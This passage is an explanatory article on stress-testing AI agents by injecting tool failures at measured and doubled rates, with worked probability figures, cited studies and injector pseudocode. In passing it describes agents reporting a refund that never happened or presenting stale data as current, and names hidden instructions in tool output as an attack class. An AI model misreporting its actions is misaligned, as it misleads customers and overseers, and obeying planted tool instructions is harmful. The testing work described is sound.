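# Stress-testing AI agents with doubled tool failure rates and randomised users, wording and latency

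## What the test does and why one run is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, which are outside programs such as a database, a payment service or an email system. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records and write software. Before deploying an agent, they usually try it on a set of tasks and count how many it completes. In most of these trials, every tool works. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, part of the documentation for an agent toolkit, describes this ordinary evaluation as a test under ideal conditions.

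A stress test runs an agent under less than ideal conditions. The tester makes the tools fail at the rate seen in real use, then at twice that rate, and varies the simulated user, the wording of the request and the response times from run to run. The runs produce a distribution of outcomes, whereas an ordinary test gives a single pass or fail.

### A refund in ten tool calls

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. (The example and its figures are invented.) The agent makes ten tool calls, each a request to an outside program. It looks up the customer's account, fetches the order, fetches the delivery record, reads the refund policy, checks that the payment cleared, checks for earlier refunds, uses a calculator to work out the amount due, sends the refund to the payment service, updates the support ticket and emails a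 confirmation.

The model reaches the payment service through the harness, the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and enforces limits such as timeouts and call budgets. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer. For each run, the tester gives it a persona, a set of traits and habits such as impatience or a tendency to mistype order numbers. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task under one set of randomly drawn conditions. Anthropic calls this a "trial" in its engineering guidance on evaluating agents.

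A tool failure is a tool call that returns an error, nothing, or a wrong or incomplete result, or returns too late. It may be an explicit error, such as a timeout or the HTTP 500 message a web server sends when it has an internal fault. It may also be a silent failure, which looks like a normal result, such as an out-of-date delivery record that still shows the kettle in transit. A task failure is a run that does not meet the task's success criteria, whatever the tools did. For the refund, the criteria might be one payment of the right amount to the original card, with a confirmation that matches what happened. An agent can hit a timeout at the second call, repeat the call and still complete the task. It can also refund the wrong sum after ten tool calls that all worked perfectly.

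The worst place for a tool failure in this task is probably the eighth call, where the payment service could make the refund and its response then get lost. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, describes the same problem for an agent that updates a support ticket: retrying may apply the update twice, assuming success may hide an update that never happened, and stopping leaves it unclear whether the update went through. To measure the effect of the surrounding software, Xu captured 96 model responses in advance and replayed them unchanged through different configurations. In 200 pairs of crash and replay trials, each of three simple configurations repeated the action 117 times. The full configuration, which keeps a durable record of every action and has the target system reject duplicates, never repeated it. Xu tested only one runtime on a controlled target, but the model's output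 was identical throughout, so the difference came entirely from the software around it. A stress test therefore measures the agent together with its harness, and a result for one harness may not carry over to another.

### Why the same agent ends differently

Suppose the agent completes the refund. If the tester runs it again and changes nothing, it may fail.

Runs differ partly because of the model itself. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random according to probabilities that it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. In practice, runs can still differ at zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of programming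 tasks. They found that a score computed from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 percentage points even at temperature zero. These scores cover a whole benchmark, so lucky runs on some tasks partly cancel unlucky runs on others, whereas a single task has no other results to offset an unusual run.

*ARIA* (2026) shows how results vary on single tasks, on a much smaller scale. It presents an agent that tests infotainment systems and reports five runs of each of six scenarios under identical conditions. In three scenarios, all five runs ended the same way. In two others, four runs reached the same verdict and one ended in an error. The sixth scenario, which needed deep navigation through the connectivity menus, produced all three possible outcomes: working, defective, and no verdict because of an error.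 The single errors in the two other scenarios came from runs that hit a retry limit first, which again suggests that the harness is as much a cause as the model.

Tool failures also make results vary from run to run. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) calculates that if ten steps depend on one another and each works 95% of the time, the whole chain works only about 60% of the time. An agent that retries sensibly will do better, but it also matters which call fails. A timeout while reading the refund policy delays the agent by a few seconds, whereas a timeout while sending the refund can lead it to send the refund twice.

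Users also vary. One customer gives the order number in the first message, while another complains for three messages and then gives the wrong number. Their wording can even cause tool errors. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a fault report in which a user's typo ended up in the name of a tool that did not exist, and the resulting call crashed the software that routes tool calls.

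An early difference also affects every later step, because the agent chooses each step based on the whole history of the run. If the third call, which fetches the delivery record, times out, the agent may ask the customer for the delivery date instead. If the customer misremembers and gives a date outside the refund period, the agent refuses a valid refund even though the other nine tools worked. Bjarnason and colleagues saw the same pattern without injecting any failures. Their runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

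A single pass is one draw from a distribution and carries little information. Suppose a tester has either an agent that completes the refund in 90% of runs or one that completes it in 70%, and considers both equally likely. After one pass, the probability that it is the better agent rises from 50% to about 56% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.7). One failure is more informative, raising the probability that it is the worse agent from 50% to 75%. Neither result is enough to identify the agent, and at a thousand refunds a day the worse one would fail two hundred more than the better one.

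### The procedure in outline

The test has five stages.

1. Measure the production rate, written 1×: the share of tool calls that fail in real deployment, tool by tool. In the refund example the payment service might fail on 2% of calls and the order database on 0.5%.

2. Run the task with no injected failures, then at 1×, then at the stress rate of 2×, which here means 4% and 1%. The runs at zero show how often the agent fails when every tool works. Without them a tester would blame the tools for mistakes that the model makes unaided.

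3. Draw the remaining conditions afresh: a persona, a paraphrase (a rewording of the request that leaves the task and its correct outcome unchanged) and latency jitter, which is random variation in how long the tools, the model or the user take to respond. The tester runs each combination at all three failure rates before drawing the next. A seed, a number that fixes the random draws, makes this possible. Runs that share task, persona, wording and seed and differ in one condition only are paired runs.

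4. Record outcomes, cost and harm. Cost covers extra tool calls, time and money. Harm needs its own column because failed runs are not equally bad: an agent that hands the case to a human has failed the task, and so has one that refunds the customer twice.

5. Compare the conditions. The drop from zero to 1× estimates what tool failures already cost the shop. The further drop at 2× indicates how much room is left if a supplier has a bad month. A second drop much steeper than the first suggests that something has run out, perhaps the call budget that the retries were using.

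Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* to test agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools. They ran each task with and without faults, using the same seeds. They kept the fault-injecting software in place but inactive during the fault-free runs, so any delay it added affected both runs in a pair. They note that the same seed produces the same faults only as long as the agent makes the same calls, and that the model's own output still varies, so pairing removes only some of the noise.

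*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) is a useful precedent for measuring harm because it counts duplicate actions separately from task success. Its results also show the risk of relying on one task. When faults rose from low to high levels, the unprotected agent's success rate for activating a customer account fell from 92% to 64%, while its rate on an invoice task fell only from 100% to 96%.

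The tester also needs to set a standard for the comparison beforehand. In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells teams to write down for each scenario which fallback should start, how much loss of function they will accept and how long recovery may take. AWS warns that without these criteria they have an interesting demonstration rather than a test.

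No published protocol appears to test an agent at its measured tool failure rate and then at exactly twice that rate. Most testers choose the rate by hand. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a series of rates from 0 to 0.5 per eligible tool step. *Simulation Runtime*, the documentation for the testing tool Attest, covers nearly everything the test needs (a persona, an error rate, latency jitter, a seed and repeated runs), but its example hard-codes a 10% error rate rather than using a measured one. Iannillo and colleagues mined real incidents from public software repositories, which gave them the mix of failures that people report but, as they acknowledge, not the rate at which tools fail in operation.

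### Where the idea comes from

The practice of deliberately causing failures comes from chaos engineering. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) define it as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production. At Netflix, where they worked, a program called Chaos Monkey shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during office hours, so engineers had to design services that survived the loss. Their experiments have a control group. For example, to check whether viewers can do without the service that remembers where they stopped watching, engineers would make it fail for a small share of users, leave it running for a similar group, and compare how many people in each group start a video. The stress test uses the same kind of comparison and also judges a system by what its users get.

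The closest precedent for the doubling also comes from this field. In *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2020) recorded how often a program's requests to the operating system failed naturally, then injected the same errors at amplified rates. In their experiment on an email server, they multiplied steady error rates by 1.2, raised very rare errors to a fixed 5%, and held fluctuating ones at their observed maximum. They amplified the rates because a program may handle an error well up to some rate and misbehave beyond it, and ordinary operation may never reveal where that point lies. The same reasoning applies to agents. For comparison, they also injected arbitrary error codes at a rate of 50%, and this harsher but cruder method missed server crashes that the realistic errors had triggered.

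When a request to a server fails, what happens next follows rules an engineer wrote, such as three retries and then a default page. An agent that receives the same error message may retry in one run, apologise to the customer in the next and report a refund that never took place in a third. Basiri and colleagues argue for experimenting in production, because no test environment reproduces everything. With a refund agent, that would mean botching real refunds, and AWS advises keeping such experiments out of production. But a test environment has no real customers, so the tester has to simulate their variety.

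Roboticists had already met this problem. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images, in which they randomised the textures, lighting, camera position and up to ten distracting objects. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would be one more variation. On real photographs, the network located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm. Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to agents, replacing sensor noise with noisy text, motors that do not behave as modelled with temporary tool errors, and physical clutter with confusingly similar tools. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, draw similar parallels and complain that agent researchers are treating an old problem as a new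 one.

The comparison is reasonable but inexact. Tobin and colleagues randomised simulated images to train a network, and it hardly mattered that most of the simulated tables looked absurd, as long as they varied enough. A test result is an average, so it depends on how often each condition comes up. If half the simulated customers are furious and few real ones are, the success rate in the test will be a poor estimate of the success rate with real customers. Their network also took in one image and returned one position, so each random draw was independent, whereas a simulated customer replies to whatever the agent has just written.

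### Random disturbance and deliberate attack

This procedure does not simulate an attacker. Iannillo and colleagues limit their faults to common production problems, such as misconfiguration, brief outages and malformed output, and exclude security attacks. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for injecting faults into tool responses, includes security cases but groups them separately from tool errors and bad data.

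Testing against random failures should be kept separate from testing against attackers, because random failures occur regardless of the damage they do, while an attacker can choose the ones that do harm. Suppose the refund agent's only flaw is that it pays twice whenever the payment service's response gets lost. If the service fails on 4% of calls in the stress test and a quarter of those failures are lost responses, the flaw shows up in about one run in a hundred, and the agent looks reliable. Someone able to suppress the response could trigger the flaw every time. Customers who lie about a broken kettle, and text planted in a tool's output to redirect the agent, also need their own tests.

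## Measuring the real tool failure rate and doubling it

A deployed agent's harness can log every tool call with the tool's name, response time, status code and any error message. Each tool's production failure rate is its number of failed calls divided by its total calls, but the tester has to decide which calls count as failures and which of those failures to reproduce, and a wrong choice can change the rate severalfold.

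### Counting failures in the logs

The tester should measure the failure rate per call rather than per task, because the test injects failures one call at a time. Suppose that 18% of refund tasks in the shop's logs hit a tool failure. At ten calls per task, about 2% of calls fail. If the tester mistook 18% for the rate per call, about 86% of the test runs would hit a failure.

Each tool also needs its own failure rate. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a takeover model in a spreadsheet. The agents got errors from 11.0% of terminal commands, 5.2% of calls to a database of US company filings, 2.8% of company-profile lookups, 1.6% of market-data calls and 0.3% of file operations. The average, weighted by how often the agents used each tool, is roughly 5.5%. That is close to the rate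 for the filings database, but half the rate for the terminal and eighteen times the rate for file operations.

The definition of a failure needs checking against real responses, because it can misclassify them. Lau and colleagues counted a call as failed if its output contained a Python error report, a non-zero exit code (a program's signal that it did not finish properly) or an explicit statement that the request had not succeeded. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a set of 206 office tasks, corrects an earlier claim about its data that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed every time it moved messages in bulk. The responses contained an empty list labelled "failed", which the classification had treated as an error.

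The measured failure rate also depends on how unfinished calls are counted. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent platform that helps run recommender systems at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. The platform sent out 1,624 commands over 78 days. Its failure rate was 21.4% if jobs still waiting count as failures, but about 16.3% if waiting is treated as a correct response, which it often is when a job needs hours of computing.

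Tools can also fail silently, returning a wrong result without an error message. Estimating how often this happens requires checking a sample of apparently successful calls against a trusted source. In one Tencent business line, for example, Ao and colleagues found an item whose weight in the live ranking was 67 times lower than the value operators saw in the configuration.

The measured failure rate also depends on where the log is kept, because many harnesses automatically retry a failed call before returning anything to the model. A log kept between the harness and the tool includes every failed attempt, while a log of what the model received includes only failures that remained after the retries. The tester should inject failures at the point where the log recorded them. Otherwise, the harness will retry failures that had already persisted through its retries, or the model will receive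 failures that the harness would normally have resolved by retrying.

### Separating tool failures from the agent's own errors

Suppose 5% of calls to the order database return an error, 2% because the database is overloaded and 3% because the agent sends order numbers in the wrong format. In the test, the agent will still send badly formatted numbers, and a realistic simulated database will still reject them. If the tester also injects errors into 5% of calls, the agent will face an error rate of about 8%. The production rate should therefore include only the 2% caused by overload, which makes the stress rate 4%.

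Most benchmark error rates cannot serve as production rates because they include agents' mistakes. The terminal in *BankerToolBench* has the highest error rate of any tool, but most of its errors came from scripts that the models had written. Two common programming mistakes, looking up an entry that does not exist and using the wrong type of data, caused almost half of the terminal's errors. The filings database needs a series of company and document identifiers, which the agents often got wrong. One agent requested a filing that was not available, received an error with instructions to list the available filings first, and sent the same request four more times. The log therefore contains several errors for a single mistake.

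Comparing models that use the same tools helps to show whether errors come from the model or the tool, because a broken tool should affect all the models about equally. In *BankerToolBench*, the error rate ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that gap may reflect which tools each model used. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used the error-prone terminal for 67% of its calls, compared with 31% for GPT-5.4.

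The email service in *EmailBench* is a simulation with no network faults or rate limits, so no real outage can occur. Even so, the share of calls that returned an error ranged from 0.3% for the two Claude models to 7.9% for GPT-5. A tester who used these figures as production outage rates would be injecting outages that never happened. The same caution applies to *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to build financial models with only a Python interpreter, a file-writing tool and no network access. With no outside service to fail, errors will come mainly from the agent's code or from the harness's limits of 50 tool turns and 30 minutes.

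Logs from live systems contain both real outages and the agents' own errors. Pipeworx's *How we cut our MCP gateway's error rate from 28% to 7%* is the company's account of its own service, which connects AI agents to 295 outside data sources. In one week, 436 of 1,579 calls (27.6%) returned an error. Many of these were requests that the source could never have answered. Agents asked an English dictionary to define "Lenz", a physicist's name, and asked the US weather service for a forecast for Tokyo. The dictionary, the weather service and a postcode lookup with limited coverage accounted for 164 of the errors. The clearest tool failure was at OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, which refused 71 of 92 calls because too many requests were coming from an internet address that Pipeworx shared with other customers of its cloud provider.

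After a round of fixes, 7 of the 101 calls over the next 24 hours returned errors, or 6.9%. Part of this improvement comes from a change in what counts as an error. When the dictionary does not know a word, the service now returns a normal response saying that it found nothing. According to Pipeworx, none of the seven remaining errors was a tool failure. In six, the user had not connected an account, and in the seventh the agent had given the wrong name for a software repository. The production tool failure rate for that day, which is the rate the stress test needs, was therefore zero, though based on only 101 calls.

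Status codes are useful for a first sort of the log, but they are not reliable. By convention, codes in the 400s mean the request was at fault and codes in the 500s mean the server was. But at Pipeworx, several tools crashed and returned a 500 when an agent left out an argument, so a tester who sorted by code would have blamed the tool for the agent's mistake. A better check is to send the logged call again, unchanged. If it now works, the tool had a temporary failure. If it fails again but a call known to be valid succeeds, the original arguments were probably wrong. The tester has to use a test account for calls that change something, such as refunds.

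Refusals caused by rate limits are harder to attribute, because the agent may have sent fifty requests in a second or other users of a shared address may have used up the allowance. If the simulated tool enforces its own limit, the tester should exclude refusals the agent caused from the injected rate.

### How precise the rate is

Suppose the payment service failed on 20 of 1,000 calls. The measured rate is 2%, but a slightly luckier or unluckier month would have given a different number. The Wilson interval, which Singh and colleagues use for their task success rates, gives a range of plausible values. For k failures in n calls, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

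(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 failures in 100 calls, from 1.3% to 3.1% for 20 in 1,000, and from 1.7% to 2.3% for 200 in 10,000. A tool that has never failed in 300 calls could still have a failure rate of up to 1.3%. Doubling its measured rate of zero would give zero, so the tester could inject failures at the top of the interval instead, or set a fixed rate, as Zhang, Morin and colleagues did for very rare system errors.

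The formula assumes that each call fails independently, but failures tend to cluster. In *EmailBench*, GPT-5.5 with reasoning had 106 failed calls, all in 18 of its 206 tasks. If the failures had been spread evenly over its calls, they would have affected about 40% of tasks. When it made another call after a failure, that call succeeded only 14% of the time. These were the agent's own errors, but outages cluster too, because a service that is down is usually still down a minute later. A thousand calls that include one long outage therefore give a much less precise estimate than a thousand independent calls, and the true interval is wider than the one the formula gives. One remedy is to resample whole days. The tester draws days from the log at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original, then recalculates the rate, and does this a few thousand times to see how much the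 rate varies.

### What doubling does to a run

If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance that a run of n calls has at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten calls, that chance is 18.3% at a failure rate of 2% and 33.5% at 4%. Doubling the rate nearly doubles the number of runs with a failure, but not quite, because some of the extra failures occur in runs that already had one.

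When tools fail at different rates, the tester multiplies together the chances that each call succeeds. In the refund example, suppose two of the ten calls go to the payment service, which fails 2% of the time, and eight go to tools that fail 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.98² × 0.995⁸, or 7.7%. Doubling both rates raises it to 15.0%.

A failed call does little harm if the agent can try again. Suppose each call fails with probability p, the agent may retry it once, and the retry is as likely to fail as any other call. Both attempts then fail with probability p². Over ten calls, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p²)¹⁰, which is 0.4% when p is 2% and 1.6% when p is 4%. Doubling the failure rate therefore multiplies the number of runs in which one retry is not enough by about four. With two retries allowed, doubling the rate would multiply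 the number of runs in which the retries are not enough by about eight, though from a much smaller base.

This all assumes the failure is over by the time the agent retries. If every outage outlasts the retry, retrying doesn't help, and the figures return to 18.3% and 33.5%. Real tools lie somewhere in between. If one failure in ten outlasts the retry and the rest are over by then, a call fails twice with probability p × (0.1 + 0.9p).

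| Ten calls, one retry each (worked figures) | Rate of 2% | Rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Some call fails at least once | 18.3% | 33.5% |
| Some call fails twice, all failures passing | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Some call fails twice, one failure in ten lasting | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Some call fails twice, all failures lasting | 18.3% | 33.5% |

Retries fail more often with a tool that fails on 2% of calls, where one failure in ten persists, than with a tool that fails on 4% of calls but only temporarily (2.3% against 1.6%). Persistence can therefore matter more than the failure rate. A tester who doubles the rate but makes every injected failure disappear on the next call may be making the test easier than real use. To avoid this, the tester can check in the log whether each failure was followed by another on the next call to the same tool with valid arguments.

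Long outages also concentrate failures in fewer runs. The last row of the table assumes that each of the ten calls faces its own independent outage. If all ten calls went to one tool that was down 2% of the time for hours at a stretch, the average failure rate would be the same, but only about 2% of runs would meet the outage. Every call in those runs would fail, so they would be much less likely to finish.

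In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) control the persistence of tool failures as a separate condition. Their software adds failures to existing benchmarks in three kinds of run. In the first, the original tool fails only temporarily, so retrying can work. In the second, one tool is blocked throughout and the agent has to find an equivalent. In the third, every route is blocked and the agent should give up and hand the task over. They argue that when failures are purely random, an agent that retries blindly can look robust because the failure happened to go away, and an agent that makes a sensible choice can look bad because the failure persisted.

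One of their comparisons varied how long failures could last. With 40% of calls failing, they raised the limits from three failures per run and no two in a row from the same tool to seven per run and up to three in a row. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed 23.9% of tasks under the first limits and 21.9% under the second. The drop was larger, from 52.2% to 41.8%, for a version of the model that they had trained on tool failures and given notes on which failures are usually temporary. The length of a failure seems to make much difference only to agents that are good at recovering. However, the number of failures allowed per run also rose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer failures.

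### Why double, and why not some other factor

One reason to test above the measured failure rate is that the measurement may be too low. If the payment service failed on 20 of 1,000 calls, a stress rate of 4% is above the whole confidence interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, and leaves some room for months when the service fails more often than usual. But with 2 failures in 100 calls, the interval extends to 7.0%, so the true rate could be higher than the doubled one. A tester with so little data would do better to collect more before choosing a stress rate.

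Doubling the failure rate also provides more evidence for the same money, because more of the runs test how the agent handles a failure. At a 2% failure rate, about 18 of every 100 ten-call runs contain at least one failure. At 4%, about 34 do. The saving can be considerable when the agent is expensive to run.

Testing at a second failure rate also shows how quickly performance falls as failures increase. A steeper drop between the real rate and double that rate may mean that runs are exhausting a call budget, but retries alone can also produce it. If failures are transient and each call gets one retry, the share of runs in which some call fails twice rises from zero with no failures to 0.4% at the real rate and 1.6% at double, so the second increase is three times the first. To tell these explanations apart, the tester has to check whether the failed runs ended at a limit.

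The effect of doubling the failure rate also depends on the starting rate. Chen and colleagues tested tool failure rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% on 402 customer-service tasks. The untrained model's success rates were 53.2%, 49.0%, 35.3% and 21.6%, a drop of 4.2 percentage points at the first doubling and 13.7 at each of the next two. For the trained version with its notes, the drops were 0.8, 5.4 and 12.2 points. These figures come from a single seed, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. Still, an agent whose success rate barely falls at one doubling may do badly at the next, and testing only up to 2× would not reveal this.

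A factor of 1.5 or 3 would serve the same purposes as two, whose main advantage is that it is easy to explain. Doubling works badly when a tool's failure rate is very low or very high. A tool that fails on 0.1% of calls would fail on 0.2%, and 98 of every 100 ten-call runs would still contain no failure. A tool that refuses 77% of calls, as OpenAlex did that week, cannot fail twice as often. Doubling every tool's rate at once also doesn't resemble a typical bad day, when one supplier usually breaks down while the others work normally.

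An alternative is to use the failure rate from the worst week in the logs. This rate is easy to interpret because it has actually occurred, and the tester can also copy the mix and length of that week's failures. But it depends on how far back the logs go and, for a tool with little traffic, partly on luck. If a tool gets 100 calls a week and its true failure rate stays at 2%, there is a 93% chance that at least one week in a year will have five or more failures, an observed rate of at least 5%. With 10,000 calls a week, luck has much less effect, and a week at 5% almost certainly reflects a real problem.

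Other testers choose a high fixed failure rate without basing it on logs. Chen and colleagues set a 40% failure rate for tool calls in their main experiments, capped at five failures per run and two in a row from the same tool. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates. Such a high rate is good at exposing weaknesses. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, 69 of the 70 combinations did worse with failures than without, by up to 46.7 percentage points. A fixed rate also lets testers compare agents whose own logs would give different rates.

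But the results do not transfer to ordinary use, because repeated failures are far more common at a 40% failure rate than at 4%. Without the limits, 99% of ten-call runs at 40% would include a failure, and 82% would include a call that fails twice in a row, compared with 1.6% at 4%. The test therefore measures how an agent copes with repeated failure, which the refund agent will seldom face unless a supplier has an outage. It also leaves out the failure that matters most for a refund, in which a call takes effect but returns an error, and a retry pays the customer twice. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, a call that returns an explicit error has never taken effect.

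Twice the measured failure rate is a reasonable default for a shop deciding whether to deploy its agent, provided the injected failures last as long as those in the logs. If the logs contain a busy week when the failure rate was much higher than that, the tester can also test the agent under that week's conditions, with the failures concentrated in the tool that broke down.

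## Injecting tool failures and delays

Once the tester has a failure rate for each tool, a program called an injector makes the tools fail at those rates. It sits between the harness and the tools, at the point where the production log recorded failures. Waiting for real failures would take too long and put customers' money at risk. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, gives similar reasons for injecting faults: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

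### What the injector does on each call

Iannillo and colleagues built an injector that handles each tool call in four stages. It reads the tool's name and arguments, decides whether and how the call should fail, carries out that decision, and logs what it did. It can pass the call through, return an error without contacting the tool, alter or delay the tool's result, or never respond.

A minimal injector for the refund agent might look like this, where `real_tool` is a test copy of the tool:

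```
call_tool(tool, args):
    n     = number of earlier calls to this tool in this run
    u     = random(seed, task, tool, n, "fail")
    kind  = draw_kind(seed, task, tool, n)
    delay = draw_delay(seed, task, tool, n)

    if u >= rate[tool]:      result = real_tool(args)
    else if kind = "error":  result = error_text[tool]
    else if kind = "lost":   real_tool(args)
                             result = timeout_text[tool]
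    else if kind = "silent": result = alter(real_tool(args))

    clock = clock + delay
    log(tool, n, u, kind, delay, result)
    return result
```

The function `random` returns a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. If the payment service's failure rate is 0.02, a call fails when its number is below 0.02.

The log matters because an injector may not inject the faults the tester planned. Iannillo and colleagues gave short-lived and intermittent faults almost 9% of the weight in their fault mix, but these produced only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired. One reason is that a permanent fault fires again on every call. Another is that they had calculated the settings for a tool that alternates between working and faulty periods. Their software instead gave a selected intermittent fault a low probability of firing on each call, and often dropped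 it before it had fired. No fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, in at least 17 cases because the agent never called a tool.

The tester should therefore compare the failure rate in the injector's log with the planned rate before looking at any results. Keeping injected failures in the same record as everything else also helps. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a toolkit that marks each injected delay on the step it affected, so a faulted run has the same structure as a normal one and the tester can compare them step by step.

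### Seeding the schedule

The tester can make each run reproducible with a single seed for the whole test, but the other inputs to the random draw also matter.

If the draw depended on the seed and the position of the call but not on the task, every task would fail at the same positions. With 100 tasks of ten calls each and a 2% failure rate, about 18 tasks should have at least one failure. With a shared pattern, there is an 82% chance that no task has a failure and an 18% chance that every task does. If the draw depended on the task but not on the position, every call in a task would get the same number. Then 2% of tasks would have ten failures and the rest would have none.

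*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* seeds each potential fault using the task, the step, the recovery attempt, the trial's seed, the failure rate and the method under test. Because the seed includes the recovery attempt, each retry gets a new random draw. Otherwise, a call that failed once would fail on every retry.

When comparing 1× with 2×, it is better to leave the failure rate out of the seed. A call whose number is 0.013 then fails at both 2% and 4%, and one whose number is 0.031 fails only at 4%. As long as the agent makes the same calls, the 2× run contains every failure of the 1× run plus extra ones, so any difference in outcome comes from the extra failures or the model's own randomness. If the rate were part of the seed, the two runs would fail in unrelated places. The same argument applies to the method when the tester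 compares two agents.

The pseudocode counts calls to each tool separately instead of numbering all the calls in a run. Suppose the agent fetches the order twice in one run and once in another. The refund is still the first refund call in both runs, so it gets the same draw. With a single count, it would be the ninth call in one run and the eighth in the other, and would get a different draw. Iannillo and colleagues used a single stream of random numbers, which has the same weakness because one extra call shifts every later draw.

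### Explicit errors and silent failures

Explicit errors test whether the agent can recover from a failure, and they are easy to inject because the tester can copy the messages from the log. Silent failures test whether the agent notices that something went wrong, so they need to be plausible. Iannillo and colleagues produced theirs by replacing random characters, swapping words or changing a value's type, and they acknowledge that they left out truncated and partial results. A garbled word in a refund policy is probably easier to spot than a day-old delivery record, which the tester can produce by answering from a saved copy of yesterday's database.

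*AgentCheck* lets a tester compare the same agent with and without one chosen failure. In the first run, every tool works, and the software records each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call. In the second run, it replays those responses but changes one of them. If the agent makes a call that was not recorded, the software sends it to the live tool. The tester can add a fix, such as automatic retries, and run the agent a third time against the same failure.

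The workbench comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 failure types. Four types affect the tool's operation: a timeout, a server error, a denied permission, and a renamed or missing field. Another four affect the data: an outdated value, two contradictory sources, an answer to a different question, and an empty result. The last four are attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's output. To pass, an agent usually has to acknowledge the problem and not invent a result, so it can pass without completing the task.

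The best of five agents, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, and the weakest, based on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. The two did about equally well against the attacks (37 and 38 out of 40), so the gap comes from the 80 scenarios with ordinary failures, of which DeepSeek passed 68 and Llama 39.

Every agent did worst on the data failures. DeepSeek passed 29 out of 40 and Llama passed 13. In one scenario, the agents had to give India's current population, but the tool returned the 2011 census figure instead of an up-to-date one. Three agents reported the census figure as current, even though the tool's response included the year. The other two noticed the year and gave a figure for 2024.

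With only ten scenarios per type, a difference of two scenarios means little. Llama passed one of the ten wrong-answer scenarios in the main comparison, but three when *AgentCheck*'s developers ran it again as a baseline for testing fixes. The developers also wrote the data scenarios themselves, and they describe the weakness on data as a hypothesis.

The workbench injects only one failure at a time, so it misses combinations of failures. If each call has a 4% chance of failing, about one in six ten-call runs with any failure will have two or more. Some combinations can matter a great deal, such as when a refund call times out and the lookup that would show whether the money went out also fails. Replaying a recorded run is best for finding out why an agent mishandles a particular failure, but estimating how often the agent fails overall requires random injection.

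Replay is also awkward for tools that change something. The first run makes real calls, and so does any later run that departs from the recording, so the developers advise using read-only or isolated servers. Replaying a refund confirmation also leaves every account balance unchanged, so the refund agent needs a simulated payment service that keeps its own accounts.

### How long a failure lasts

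Because *AgentCheck* changes a single response, the failure is gone by the next call. This is realistic for a brief timeout but not for a permission refusal, which normally lasts until someone changes the account's rights. When the developers added automatic retries to Llama, its score on timeouts rose from 3 to 10 out of 10, and so did its score on permission refusals. The second improvement is probably an artefact, since a real system would normally have refused the retry too. Retries did not help with out-of-date data, where the score fell from 4 to 3.

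A simple way to inject lasting failures is to let each tool switch between working and failing. Before each call, a working tool breaks with probability a, and a broken tool recovers with probability d. An outage lasts 1/d calls on average, and in the long run a fraction a/(a + d) of calls fail. For a failure rate of 2% and outages averaging five calls, d is 0.2 and a is about 0.0041.

The tester can double this rate by raising a or lowering d. Raising a to about 0.0083 gives about twice as many outages of the same length. Lowering d to about 0.098 leaves outages as frequent as before but makes them last about ten calls. Lowering d is harder on an agent that retries, because its retries are more likely to fall within the same outage. Raising a is the better choice if outages should stay as long as those in the logs.

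If every run begins with the tool working, early calls are less likely to fall during an outage, so the failure rate over ten calls averages only about 1.3% instead of 2%. To correct this, the tester starts 2% of runs with the tool already broken.

Measuring an outage's length in calls also penalises agents for waiting. A real outage ends after some time has passed, however often the agent calls. If an injected outage ends after five calls, an agent that retries five times in a row gets through, while one that sensibly waits a minute and tries again does not. To reward waiting, the injector has to measure outages in time, which requires a clock.

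### How the error reaches the model

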